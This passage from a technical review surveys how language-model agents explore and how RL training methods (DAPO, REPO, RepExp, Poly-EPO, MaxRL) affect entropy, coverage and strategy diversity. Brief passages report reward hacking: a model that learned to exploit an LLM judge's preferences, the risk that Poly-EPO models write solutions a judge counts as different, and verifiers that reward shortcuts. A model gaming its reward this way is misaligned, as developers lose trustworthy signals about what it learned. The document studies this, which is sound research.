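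JafariRaviz and colleagues also tried replacing the growing record of queries with a summary at regular intervals. At the best settings, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 0.62 in HillSearch, 0.82 in TreeSearch and 0.66 in MaxSatSearch. The summaries contained no new results, but they did give the model advice. In HillSearch, for example, they listed the gaps it hadn't searched and included a question about whether it might be stuck near a local peak. The improvement may be due as much to this advice as to the shorter history.

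### Looking for evidence against a guess

An agent can run many tests and still learn little if it expects the same result from all of them. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asking them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fits, but it fits both rules. Testing 1, 2, 3 would show that the suspected rule is too narrow.

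Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of this task to eleven models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. Each had up to 45 turns to test triples and guess the rule. The researchers measured confirmation bias by the ratio of tests that did not fit the model's current guess to tests that did. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a success rate of 73% and a ratio of 0.66. Most of the others had ratios below 0.5.

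A low ratio isn't always a fault. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, a compatible test can disprove the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that the hidden rules in their study were generally broad.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" tells it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. They report that these instructions raised the success rate from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures match the average for the six reasoning models only. Across the five models without reasoning, the average success rate was 19% without either instruction, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal.

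Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but the ratio doesn't explain all the differences. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success rate from 50% to 59% and left its ratio almost unchanged. The instructions may help partly by leading models to run more informative tests of either kind.

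Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the models' own tests from the Think-in-Opposites condition, so that the models would make similar tests without the instruction. Success on new rules rose to about the level reached with the instruction. The models also improved at a different task, finding out which objects switch on a machine.

The fine-tuning transferred somewhat to mathematics. When told that its answers were wrong and given up to five more attempts, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 33% for the original. The 32-billion-parameter model improved only from 73% to 80%, which could be chance. The transfer tests compared each fine-tuned model only with its original version. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned on ordinary tests as well would show how much of the gain comes from looking for counterexamples.

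### A new candidate or another reading

Repeating a test in the Wason task is useless because the answers are reliable. In a laboratory, however, a high reading may come from a good candidate or a lucky measurement, and a second reading helps to tell them apart. Karim and Keon studied this problem in *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), using a simulated search for a good protein.

Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, which gives 160,000 possibilities. The agent can take 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. Readings vary randomly by about 7% of the true value, and only 7% of candidates work at all. At the end, the agent picks one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value, up to a maximum of 8.76. The values came from one artificial set and two sets from real protein experiments, with the amino acids renamed so that a model couldn't answer from memory.

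The table shows the share of measurements that each model used on candidates it had already ordered, and the value of its final pick. GB1 is one of the real proteins. The simple rule tries small changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round.

| Model | Re-tests, artificial values | Final pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
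| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested candidates far too often. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of only 3.9 different candidates per search, and DeepSeek V3.1 measured 2.4. GPT-6.1 Sol re-tested slightly more than Karim and Keon's simple rules on the artificial values. On GB1, it did about as well as the simple rule, with a small and uncertain lead.

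Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the artificial values, where the best candidates are so close together that a single reading can easily misrank them. It had measured its final pick only once in 78% of those searches. On GB1 the best candidates are further apart, so re-testing is hardly worthwhile, and even Gemini's 11% was more than the simple rule needed. The right amount of re-testing depends on the problem, and Karim and Keon chose the simple rule's number of re-tests after seeing which worked best in each case, whereas the models had to decide without that information.

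To find out why three of the models re-tested so much, Karim and Keon gave them different kinds of help. A running summary of their readings and a description of how the values were arranged each changed the share of re-tests by less than five percentage points. A menu of ten untried candidates cut that share by 18 to 31 points. On GB1, the menu also improved the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points each.

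These models were probably not re-testing to be certain about their results, because they still re-tested heavily when every reading was exact. The simulation rejects an order for a candidate that doesn't work, and the agent loses the measurement if three replacements also fail. Ordering a known candidate avoids this risk. The menu also ranks its suggestions with a statistical model fitted to the readings, so it does part of the search as well as supplying names.

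The menu made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already had plenty of candidates. Karim and Keon replayed its searches, using the last round to re-test its three leading candidates instead. This recovered only 23% of the value the model had lost by picking the wrong candidate from those it had measured, because it had measured dozens of candidates only once and had just four measurements left.

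All five models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Turning it on only reduced re-testing from 75% to 69% for Opus 4.7 and from 94% to 82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents also had no tools, and an agent that could write a program to analyse its readings might choose differently.

### How much depends on the model and the task?

To compare failures across tasks, researchers need to separate poor exploration from poor use of what the agent found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measures how much reward an agent could have earned by making the best use of the information it had gathered. Any shortfall that remains even then comes from exploration. By this measure, models with better language understanding and reasoning tended to explore better.

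Karim and Keon divide the lost value in a similar way, and the two newest models they tested lost it differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro found good candidates but lost more than the simple rule by picking the wrong one, while GPT-6.1 Sol picked well from a weaker set. Park, Kim and colleagues also set out to measure such errors in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (April 2026). Their environments contain no noise, as Karim and Keon point out, so a second reading never reveals anything new. An agent that trusts single readings, as Gemini 3.1 Pro does, would lose nothing by doing so in those environments.

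Models can also fail to explore when they set out to do so. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five recent models choose experiments from seven real datasets. The models' reasoning mentioned exploring in 92% of cases, but their choices stayed close to experiments already listed in the prompt. Models without tools explored little or no more when their stated aim to explore was stronger. Removing the past results from the prompt restored exploration.

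The models in this study also changed their beliefs too much in response to new results, whereas confirmation bias would suggest too little change. Both findings could hold, because an agent can overreact to each result and still choose uninformative tests. With the chemical names and descriptions in the prompt, the models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets, but no set-up clearly beat an average statistical method across all seven. Akke and colleagues found that prior knowledge helped on average but sometimes did harm.

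People are a useful comparison because they also have to decide when to stop gathering evidence. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked adults and six models to work out which of four objects switch on a machine. Any one of these special objects is enough under an OR rule, while all of them must be present under an AND rule. There are 32 possible explanations, and no test is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those remaining, so no strategy can guarantee the answer in fewer than five tests.

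The table counts the cases in which the adult or model identified both the objects and the rule.

| Who chose the tests | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
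| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fall short of the best people under the AND rule, but they chose these "top" participants for their perfect scores, and GPT-5 did better than the average adult. The model results are also less certain than they look from the counts, because each model faced only six arrangements of objects. It faced each one four times at a temperature of 0, so the repeated trials may have been nearly identical.

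The AND rule is harder because a successful test with two objects doesn't show whether both were needed. DeepSeek Reasoner solved every OR problem but only a third of the AND problems, so the same model can look like an excellent or a poor investigator depending on the rule. Running more tests didn't guarantee success. GPT-5 solved more than twice as many AND problems as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it used fewer tests on the ones it solved, an average of 10.4 compared with 13.8.

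GPT-5's good results here contrast with its score of 0.63 in TreeSearch, where a short program scored 0.96. With four objects, a model can list every explanation and check which ones a test would rule out. It can't do this for a tree with 772 nodes and unknown rewards. JafariRaviz and colleagues also limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

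## Which changes to training make a model explore more?

Restarts, menus of untried options and better prompts can widen a model's search without changing its parameters. Developers can also change the training so that the model produces more varied rollouts by itself, though the methods for doing this don't all broaden the same thing. Some keep the policy's entropy from falling or add a reward for unusual answers. Others score several answers as a set or give more weight to problems that the model seldom solves.

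### How clipping affects entropy

GRPO usually makes several updates with each batch of rollouts. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the rollouts, so the algorithm tracks how far each token's probability has moved:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Clipping stops training from raising a token's probability once $w$ passes an upper limit, usually 1.2, and from lowering it once $w$ falls below a lower limit, usually 0.8.

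Because the limits are proportional, the upper one restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the upper limit, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28, which lets rare tokens gain more probability from each batch. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every token stays within DAPO's limits, entropy can fall by at most 20% per batch and rise by at most 28%.

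They also found that rounding can undo DAPO's adjustment. Common training software rounds the logarithms of the probabilities to BF16, a number format with two or three significant digits. A probability of 1% has a logarithm of −4.6, where neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.03 apart, so rounding can change $w$ by up to 3%. On average, rounding makes $w$ slightly too high, because taking the exponential magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which tends to lower entropy.

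Rounding changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when Petrenko and colleagues kept the logarithms at full precision and switched training to FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on Qwen3-8B rose rapidly instead of collapsing. They conclude that some published cases of entropy collapse may be artefacts of numerical precision.

However, the upward bias may be too small to be the main reason. By the paper's formula, it averages less than 0.01% for a token with a probability of 1%. FP16 also brings the probabilities computed in training closer to those computed by the software that generates the rollouts, which could account for much of the difference.

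### Steering entropy during training

The standard way to preserve entropy is to add a bonus, $\beta H$, to the training objective. But a fixed $\beta$ is hard to choose, because it gives the bonus the same weight whether entropy is collapsing or rising. If $\beta$ is too large, entropy can keep growing until the model writes nonsense. Çağatan and Zhao's gridworld agents ran into both problems. Calculating the bonus exactly also takes a lot of memory, since it requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position.

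Petrenko and colleagues' method, Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization (REPO), changes the advantage of each token instead:

$$A_{\text{REPO}}(s,a) = A(s,a) - \beta_s\left(\log \pi(a \mid s) - \overline{\log \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\right)$$

The bar denotes the policy's average log-probability in that state. If a token's log-probability is below this average, the bracketed term is negative, so subtracting it raises the token's advantage.

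The version they tested, REPO-R, makes the correction proportional to the size of the original advantage. It multiplies a positive advantage by $1 - \zeta \log \pi$ and a negative one by $1 + \zeta \log \pi$, where $\zeta$ sets the strength. At $\zeta = 0.05$, the highest value they allowed, a token with a probability of 2% gets about 20% more credit in a successful rollout and 20% less blame in a failed one. A token with a probability of 98% gets almost the same credit or blame as before.

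A simple controller adjusts $\zeta$ during training. It measures the policy's entropy at the start, then doubles $\zeta$ when entropy is below that level and halves it when entropy is above. If entropy stays too high, $\zeta$ turns negative and the correction pushes entropy down. REPO needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, so it takes no extra memory.

Their other method, ADAPO, controls entropy through DAPO's upper clipping limit. The limit starts at 1.28, a margin of 0.28 above 1. When entropy is below its starting level, ADAPO widens the margin by 5%, up to 0.32. When entropy is above that level, it narrows the margin by 5%, down to 0.2. The lower limit stays at 0.8.

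Petrenko and colleagues tested these methods on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by writing Python code that operates software. They trained on 90 tasks. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over three training runs, with the change in entropy measured at each run's best checkpoint.

| Method | Standard test tasks | Harder test tasks | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | 46% | −57% |
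| GRPO with an adaptive entropy bonus | 71% | 49% | +27% |
| GRPO with REPO-R | 73% | 54% | +7% |
| DAPO | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 78% | 58% | +102% |
| RLOO | 77% | 61% | −36% |

Entropy nearly quadrupled under DAPO, so it can grow sharply even without an entropy bonus. ADAPO reduced the growth but did not stop it. REPO-R beat the ordinary entropy bonus by two points on the standard tasks and five on the harder ones, although its score on the harder tasks varied by about six points between runs. Another version, REPO-D, is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus but uses less memory and gives less noisy updates. GSPO, which clips according to the average change over a whole response, scored 51% on the harder tasks.

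RLOO's result makes it harder to attribute these gains to entropy. RLOO makes only one update per batch and has no entropy control, yet it did about as well as ADAPO even though its entropy fell by more than a third. Its best run set what was then the AppWorld record, 79% on the standard tasks and 71% on the harder ones. Much of the damage that REPO and ADAPO repair may therefore come from reusing rollouts. But RLOO has to wait for new rollouts before every update, which slows training spread across many machines.

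Controlling entropy brought no clear benefit on competition mathematics. Qwen3-32B scored 51% on AIME 2024 when trained with GRPO, 49% with REPO-R, 46% with ADAPO and 43% with DAPO. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that earlier training had already optimised the Qwen3 models heavily for AIME.

The starting model also mattered. With Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld, entropy collapsed quickly under RLOO but not under LOOP, an algorithm very similar to GRPO.

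Entropy may matter more when training continues on another task. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either AIME-style mathematics or AppWorld, then switched to the other. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly after the switch, while those trained with DAPO or REPO-R started the second stage with high entropy and kept exploring.

### A bonus for unusual answers

A rare token may only be a synonym for a common one. Tuyls and colleagues therefore measure novelty over whole responses. At every token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long vector that it uses to predict the next token. Their method, RepExp, averages these vectors over a response and compresses the result to 512 numbers, which gives a vector $h_i$ for rollout $i$. The reward for that rollout is then

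$$r_i + \beta\, h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

where $r_i$ is the verifier's reward, $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how strongly the group's vectors point in each direction, and the bonus is largest for a response whose direction few others share.

Suppose seven of eight vectors are identical, the eighth is at right angles to them, all have length 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The seven responses with identical vectors each get a bonus of $1/(7+1)$, or 0.125, and the eighth gets $1/(1+1)$, or 0.5. The bonus shrinks as more vectors point the same way, much as the UCB bonus on the grid shrank with repeated moves. Unlike a count, it can also reflect partial similarity between responses.

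But the grid learner's counts covered its whole history, while $\Sigma$ covers only the current group. A method the model tried a thousand times earlier in training still gets a large bonus if only one of the current rollouts uses it. RepExp can therefore help keep several methods in use, but it doesn't direct the model towards methods it has never tried.

The bonus also affects training when every rollout fails. The verifier's rewards are then all zero, but the bonuses differ, so GRPO makes the more unusual failures more likely. This could move the model towards a method that eventually works, or just towards odd responses.

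Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO and with RepExp. The GRPO model was more accurate than the base model when given a few attempts per problem, but less accurate when given many. RepExp preserved or improved the base model's coverage over many attempts, though with only a few it was sometimes slightly less accurate than the alternatives. On AIME 2024, the RepExp model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. A competing method, which gives larger rewards to correct responses that are improbable under the current policy, did slightly better than RepExp on AIME below 64 attempts and worse above that.

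RepExp's responses to MATH problems were also less probable under the base model than GRPO's. Tuyls and colleagues read this as evidence that RepExp did more than amplify the base model's existing behaviour. But a response can be improbable because of its wording alone, so the measurement doesn't show that the trained model used new methods.

They also tested the bonus without training. They sampled a large pool of answers to each problem, then repeatedly picked the answer most unlike those already picked and sent it to the verifier. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this method used the verifier over 50% more efficiently to find a correct answer on four sets of problems. The model still has to write the whole pool, so the method saves only on checking. That could be worthwhile where checking is expensive, as in protein design. With a protein-generating model, the average number of sequences to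 check before finding a plausible one fell from 240.3 to 6.7, although the checks were software predictions rather than laboratory tests.

The method depends on the quality of the hidden states. Weak models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct did no better with it, or did worse. It also did not help when Tuyls and colleagues sampled the pool at a high temperature, probably because incoherent answers look novel too.

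*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) applies the counting idea to final answers instead of hidden states. This is simpler, but a count of answers can't distinguish two methods that lead to the same answer.

### Scoring several answers as a set

When a developer adds a novelty bonus to the reward, a response can earn credit either for being right or for being different, and the developer has to decide how much each is worth. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, avoid choosing this weight by scoring sets of answers for both qualities together. A language model acting as a judge first sorts all the rollouts on a problem into clusters by their reasoning strategy. A set of $n$ rollouts then gets the score

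$$f = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right) \times \frac{\text{number of clusters in the set}}{n}$$

A set with no correct answers scores zero, however varied it is. The algorithm forms every possible set of $n$ from the available rollouts. Each set's advantage is its score minus the average score, and each rollout's advantage is the average advantage of all the sets that contain it.

In an example with four rollouts and sets of three, two algebraic solutions (A1 and A2) are correct, while a third algebraic attempt (A3) and a geometric attempt (G) fail.

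| Set | Mean reward | Clusters ÷ 3 | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| A1, A2, G | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 | +0.17 |
| A1, A3, G | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| A2, A3, G | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.22 | −0.06 |

Averaging over the three sets that contain each rollout gives A1, A2 and G an advantage of +0.02 each, and A3 −0.06. The failed geometric attempt gets the same credit as the two correct solutions because it makes the sets it belongs to more varied. GRPO would give both failures the same negative advantage. Poly-EPO therefore makes the model more likely to try geometry again, and a later attempt might succeed.

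Poly-EPO can also favour a failed attempt over correct ones. If A3 had been correct as well, the failed geometric attempt would get +0.03 and the three correct solutions −0.01 each, so training would push the model away from correct answers. Orney and colleagues see the lasting incentive to explore as a strength, because it persists as the model improves, but here it works against accuracy. If all four attempts fail, every set scores zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Unlike RepExp, Poly-EPO therefore needs at least one success in a group to learn from it.

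Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Polaris-53K, a set of mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the judge. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that added a bonus for rollouts in small clusters. On held-out mathematics problems, Poly-EPO improved coverage by up to 20%. The base model overtook both GRPO versions with as few as 32 attempts.

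Poly-EPO and the added bonus used the same clusters, so Poly-EPO's lead comes from how the two methods use them, though it may also depend on how well the researchers chose the size of the bonus. Majority votes among Poly-EPO's answers were at least as accurate as those of the other methods, even though its answers agreed with each other less often.

During training, the number of strategies among GRPO's correct rollouts started to fall after about 200 steps, while Poly-EPO's kept rising. But the same judge counted and rewarded these strategies, so the model might have learned to write solutions that the judge would count as different. Orney and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The judge also has to read all the rollouts on a problem together, which becomes difficult if they are long.

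On two artificial tasks with unlimited valid answers, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. In one, the model had to find any point on a curve such as $y = x^2 + 3x + 7$. Each different point counted as a different strategy, so no judge was necessary. But (1, 11) and (2, 17) both come from choosing a value for $x$ and calculating $y$, so the count measures variety in answers more than in methods.

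Other set-based methods reward a set if it contains at least one correct answer, which directly targets pass@k. Orney and colleagues show that if all answers in the set share this reward, an incorrect answer never gets a positive advantage, however original it is.

### Giving hard problems more weight

A model can also lose coverage because training concentrates on problems it can already solve. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) changes how much each problem counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the probability of success, $p$, averaged over problems. Its method, MaxRL, aims to maximise the average of $\log p$ instead, much as supervised training maximises the log-probability of the right answer.

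To see the difference, start with the series $-\log(1-x) = x + x^2/2 + x^3/3 + \dots$ and set $x = 1-p$:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. Taking the gradient of both sides gives

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter most for problems that the model rarely solves. As noted earlier, the gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$. The factor $k$ cancels, and what remains is a geometric series:

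$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

So a problem the model solves with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one it solves with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100.

Putting this into practice takes a one-line change to GRPO's advantage, which is to divide by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\mu}$$

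When one of eight attempts succeeds, MaxRL gives the success an advantage of +7 and each failure −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. The two methods give the same advantages when four attempts succeed, and MaxRL makes a smaller update than GRPO when seven do. MaxRL skips groups with no successes, whereas Bayesian Boundary Gating gives those groups the most weight.

With a group of $N$ rollouts, MaxRL's update includes on average only the first $N-1$ terms of the series, which gives a weight of $(1-(1-p)^{N-1})/p$. The table compares the weights, using the large-group limit for GRPO.

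| Probability of success | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 rollouts | MaxRL, unlimited rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

With 16 rollouts, MaxRL gives hard problems only moderately more weight than GRPO does. The two methods differ more on easy problems, since GRPO gives problems that the model almost always solves as much weight as those it almost never solves. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that this weighting may contribute to GRPO's loss of coverage, which fits Yuan and colleagues' argument about overtraining.

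MaxRL and GRPO were each used to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on Polaris-53K, with 16 rollouts per problem. Across four benchmarks, MaxRL achieved higher coverage than both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight cases, with pass@1 similar to or better than GRPO's. With a perfect way to check answers, MaxRL matched GRPO's performance using 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples.

MaxRL can improve more slowly than GRPO at first. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters for 50 passes over GSM8K, GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook it after about 30 and continued to improve. In a maze task with new mazes throughout training, MaxRL with 16 rollouts per maze outperformed GRPO with 128.

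MaxRL preserves coverage, but it doesn't directly encourage a model to use several methods on the same problem. For a single group of rollouts, it changes the size of GRPO's update but not its direction. When two methods are both correct, training therefore still favours the more likely one, as it favoured method A over method B in the earlier example.

The extra weight on rare successes also makes a faulty verifier more dangerous. If the only accepted answer to a hard problem is a lucky guess or a shortcut, MaxRL reinforces it more strongly than GRPO would. Xiong and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar aim by varying the number of rollouts per problem. Tajwar and colleagues avoid this because it complicates training.

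### Different wording or different approaches?

Entropy, distances between vectors and coverage can all rise without the model using more methods. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested some common measures of diversity against human judgement. They count two solutions as different approaches if the solutions use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or take different viewpoints, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

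Seventeen people with degrees in engineering-related fields compared 80 pairs of correct solutions to MATH problems. Two people judged each pair and agreed 80% of the time. Standard measures based on overlapping words or embeddings (vectors representing meaning) often didn't match their judgments. A slightly reworded solution could score as less similar to the original than a solution that used a different approach. Much of the text had nothing to do with the approach, since correct solutions to the same problem typically shared about 61% of their words.

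Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to sort solutions by approach. It agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, and gave a different answer on only two of the 64 pairs where both people had agreed. They applied it to 469 problems with at least three workable approaches, and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with Claude Sonnet 5.

The table compares GRPO with methods that reward diversity, using two Qwen2.5 models. DQO rewards differences between embeddings. One version of DIVER rewards differences in text, and the other rewards differences in equations. "Approaches" is the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem.

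| Method | 3B model, pass@32 | 3B model, approaches | 7B model, pass@32 | 7B model, approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.3% | 2.30 | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 64.4% | 1.79 | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| DQO | 63.9% | 1.85 | 66.2% | 1.51 |
| DIVER, text | 65.9% | 1.52 | 72.2% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 66.7% | 1.88 | 71.1% | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model. At 7 billion parameters, models trained with any of the three diversity methods used fewer approaches than the model trained with plain GRPO. Yet pass@32 rose in nearly every case, so a model can solve more problems given many attempts while using fewer approaches to each one. The coverage gains from RepExp, Poly-EPO and MaxRL are useful, but they aren't evidence that those models use a wider range of approaches.

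Lee and colleagues did not test those three methods, though DQO's reward is broadly similar to RepExp's. They also trained a model with a reward closer to Poly-EPO's, based on a judge's assessment of how many approaches the model's solutions used. The model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of using more approaches. Poly-EPO may be less vulnerable to this, because a set of solutions must include correct answers to score. But its judge is only a 4-billion-parameter model, and nobody has compared its clusters with human labels in this way.

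More varied approaches would probably be useful. Lee and colleagues found that extra computation at inference time brought larger gains when the candidate solutions used distinct approaches.

### Better scores without more exploration

Higher accuracy after training doesn't show that a model explored more. Petrenko and colleagues cite two studies that raised accuracy in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues trained models only to minimise entropy, which directly discourages exploration. Shao and colleagues gave out rewards at random, which contain no information about which answers are right, so any gain must come from something else.

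Petrenko and colleagues attribute both results to sharpening. If a model's most likely answers are already its best ones, making them still more likely raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. Training that minimises entropy clearly has this sharpening effect. It is less clear why training on random rewards would, because random rewards should raise a token's probability as often as they lower it.

Clipping could supply the missing bias. If a token starts with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit of 1.2 times that value is above 1, so it never restricts the token's rise, but the lower limit stops the token from falling below 0.72. Both limits apply to a token that starts at 0.01. Random updates would therefore tend to favour tokens that were already likely, and entropy would fall even though the rewards didn't favour those tokens.

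To show that exploration improved pass@1, researchers would have to rule out sharpening, for example by training the same model with random rewards and the same clipping limits. Sharpening is less likely to explain gains in coverage, since it usually lowers coverage.

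## Does broader exploration in training improve results on unfamiliar tasks?

A model that solves more problems of a familiar kind won't necessarily do better on unfamiliar ones, so the claim that broader exploration improves results on unfamiliar tasks needs its own test.

In a fair test, researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same problems, with the same verifier and the same amount of computation, but make one explore more widely. They would compare the copies on OOD tasks once both had reached the same accuracy on familiar ones. Otherwise a better OOD score might only reflect better learning of the training tasks, as EDE's may have done on BigFish. They would also have to choose the OOD tasks in advance. If exploration made no difference and they compared the copies on five unrelated sets of tasks, the more exploratory copy would still come out ahead on at least one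 set about 97% of the time.

The researchers would also need to check that the second copy actually explored more, because Lee and colleagues found that a model trained with a reward for diversity can end up using fewer approaches. The experiments closest to a fair test each fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### A good strategy that doesn't carry over

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model the Python code for a function $f$ and an output $y$, and asked for several different inputs $x$ with $f(x) = y$. The inputs and outputs are strings of digits. One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, ignoring the sign, and compares the last digit with the first. If the output is 22, the model can write $|a-b| = 2$ and read off answers such as 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The model can also guess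 whole strings and check each one, which they call enumeration. A six-digit output has a million possible input strings. Derivation reduces these to at most 320, because once the model chooses the first digit, each later digit has at most two possible values.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 functions of this kind, where several inputs can give the same output. Each problem gave an output of four to six digits and asked for two answers. The familiar test used six new functions built from similar operations. Three harder tests used the same six functions but asked for more answers, gave longer outputs, or did both. The largest shift, Length Change, used new functions whose outputs are one digit longer or shorter than their inputs. Scores include partial credit when only some answers are right.

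On the familiar test, the trained model scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its responses. On the three hardest tests, it used derivation in less than 50% of its responses. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the problems only required more answers, but fell to 6% on Length Change. In most failures, the model kept guessing strings until it reached the token limit. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified the strategies, and its labels matched Pang and Wang's on 96 of 100 sampled responses.

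The model had therefore found the better strategy in training, been rewarded for it and come to use it most of the time. It stopped using the strategy when the problems changed, so a failure to discover it in training can't explain the result.

### Making the weaker strategy fail

Pang and Wang then trained a second model on an equal mixture of the original tasks and tasks with exactly one right answer. It was about as accurate as the first model on the familiar test, but it scored 25.2% on Length Change, compared with 6.0% for the first model. Across three training runs, Length Change scores averaged 21.7% with the mixture and 5.3% without it, and the share of derivation was 93% compared with 48%.

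The added tasks make guessing much less rewarding. In the example with the output 22, 16 of the 100 two-digit strings are right, so ten different guesses would include a right one 84% of the time. If only one string were right, ten guesses would include it 10% of the time. With four to six digits, guessing would almost never work.

Training favours derivation more strongly when guessing rarely succeeds. Suppose a model derives the answer half the time and guesses half the time, and derivation succeeds in 90% of attempts. If guessing succeeds in 80%, the average reward is 0.85, and derivation averages 0.05 above that. If guessing succeeds in 10%, the average reward is 0.50, and derivation averages 0.40 above that. Even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the advantage of derivation is nearly six times as large in the second case.

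Pang and Wang explain the effect in terms of information. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers and $\mathcal{Y}^*$ the set of right ones, finding a right answer takes

$$D = \log_2\frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{|\mathcal{Y}^*|}$$

bits. A six-digit problem with one right answer takes about 20. Working out one digit supplies 3.3 of them, while ruling out one string in a million supplies about 0.0000014. If each token chooses between at most $b$ options, a response of $T$ tokens can supply at most $T\log_2 b$ bits, so a model that guesses runs out of room first as the problems get longer.

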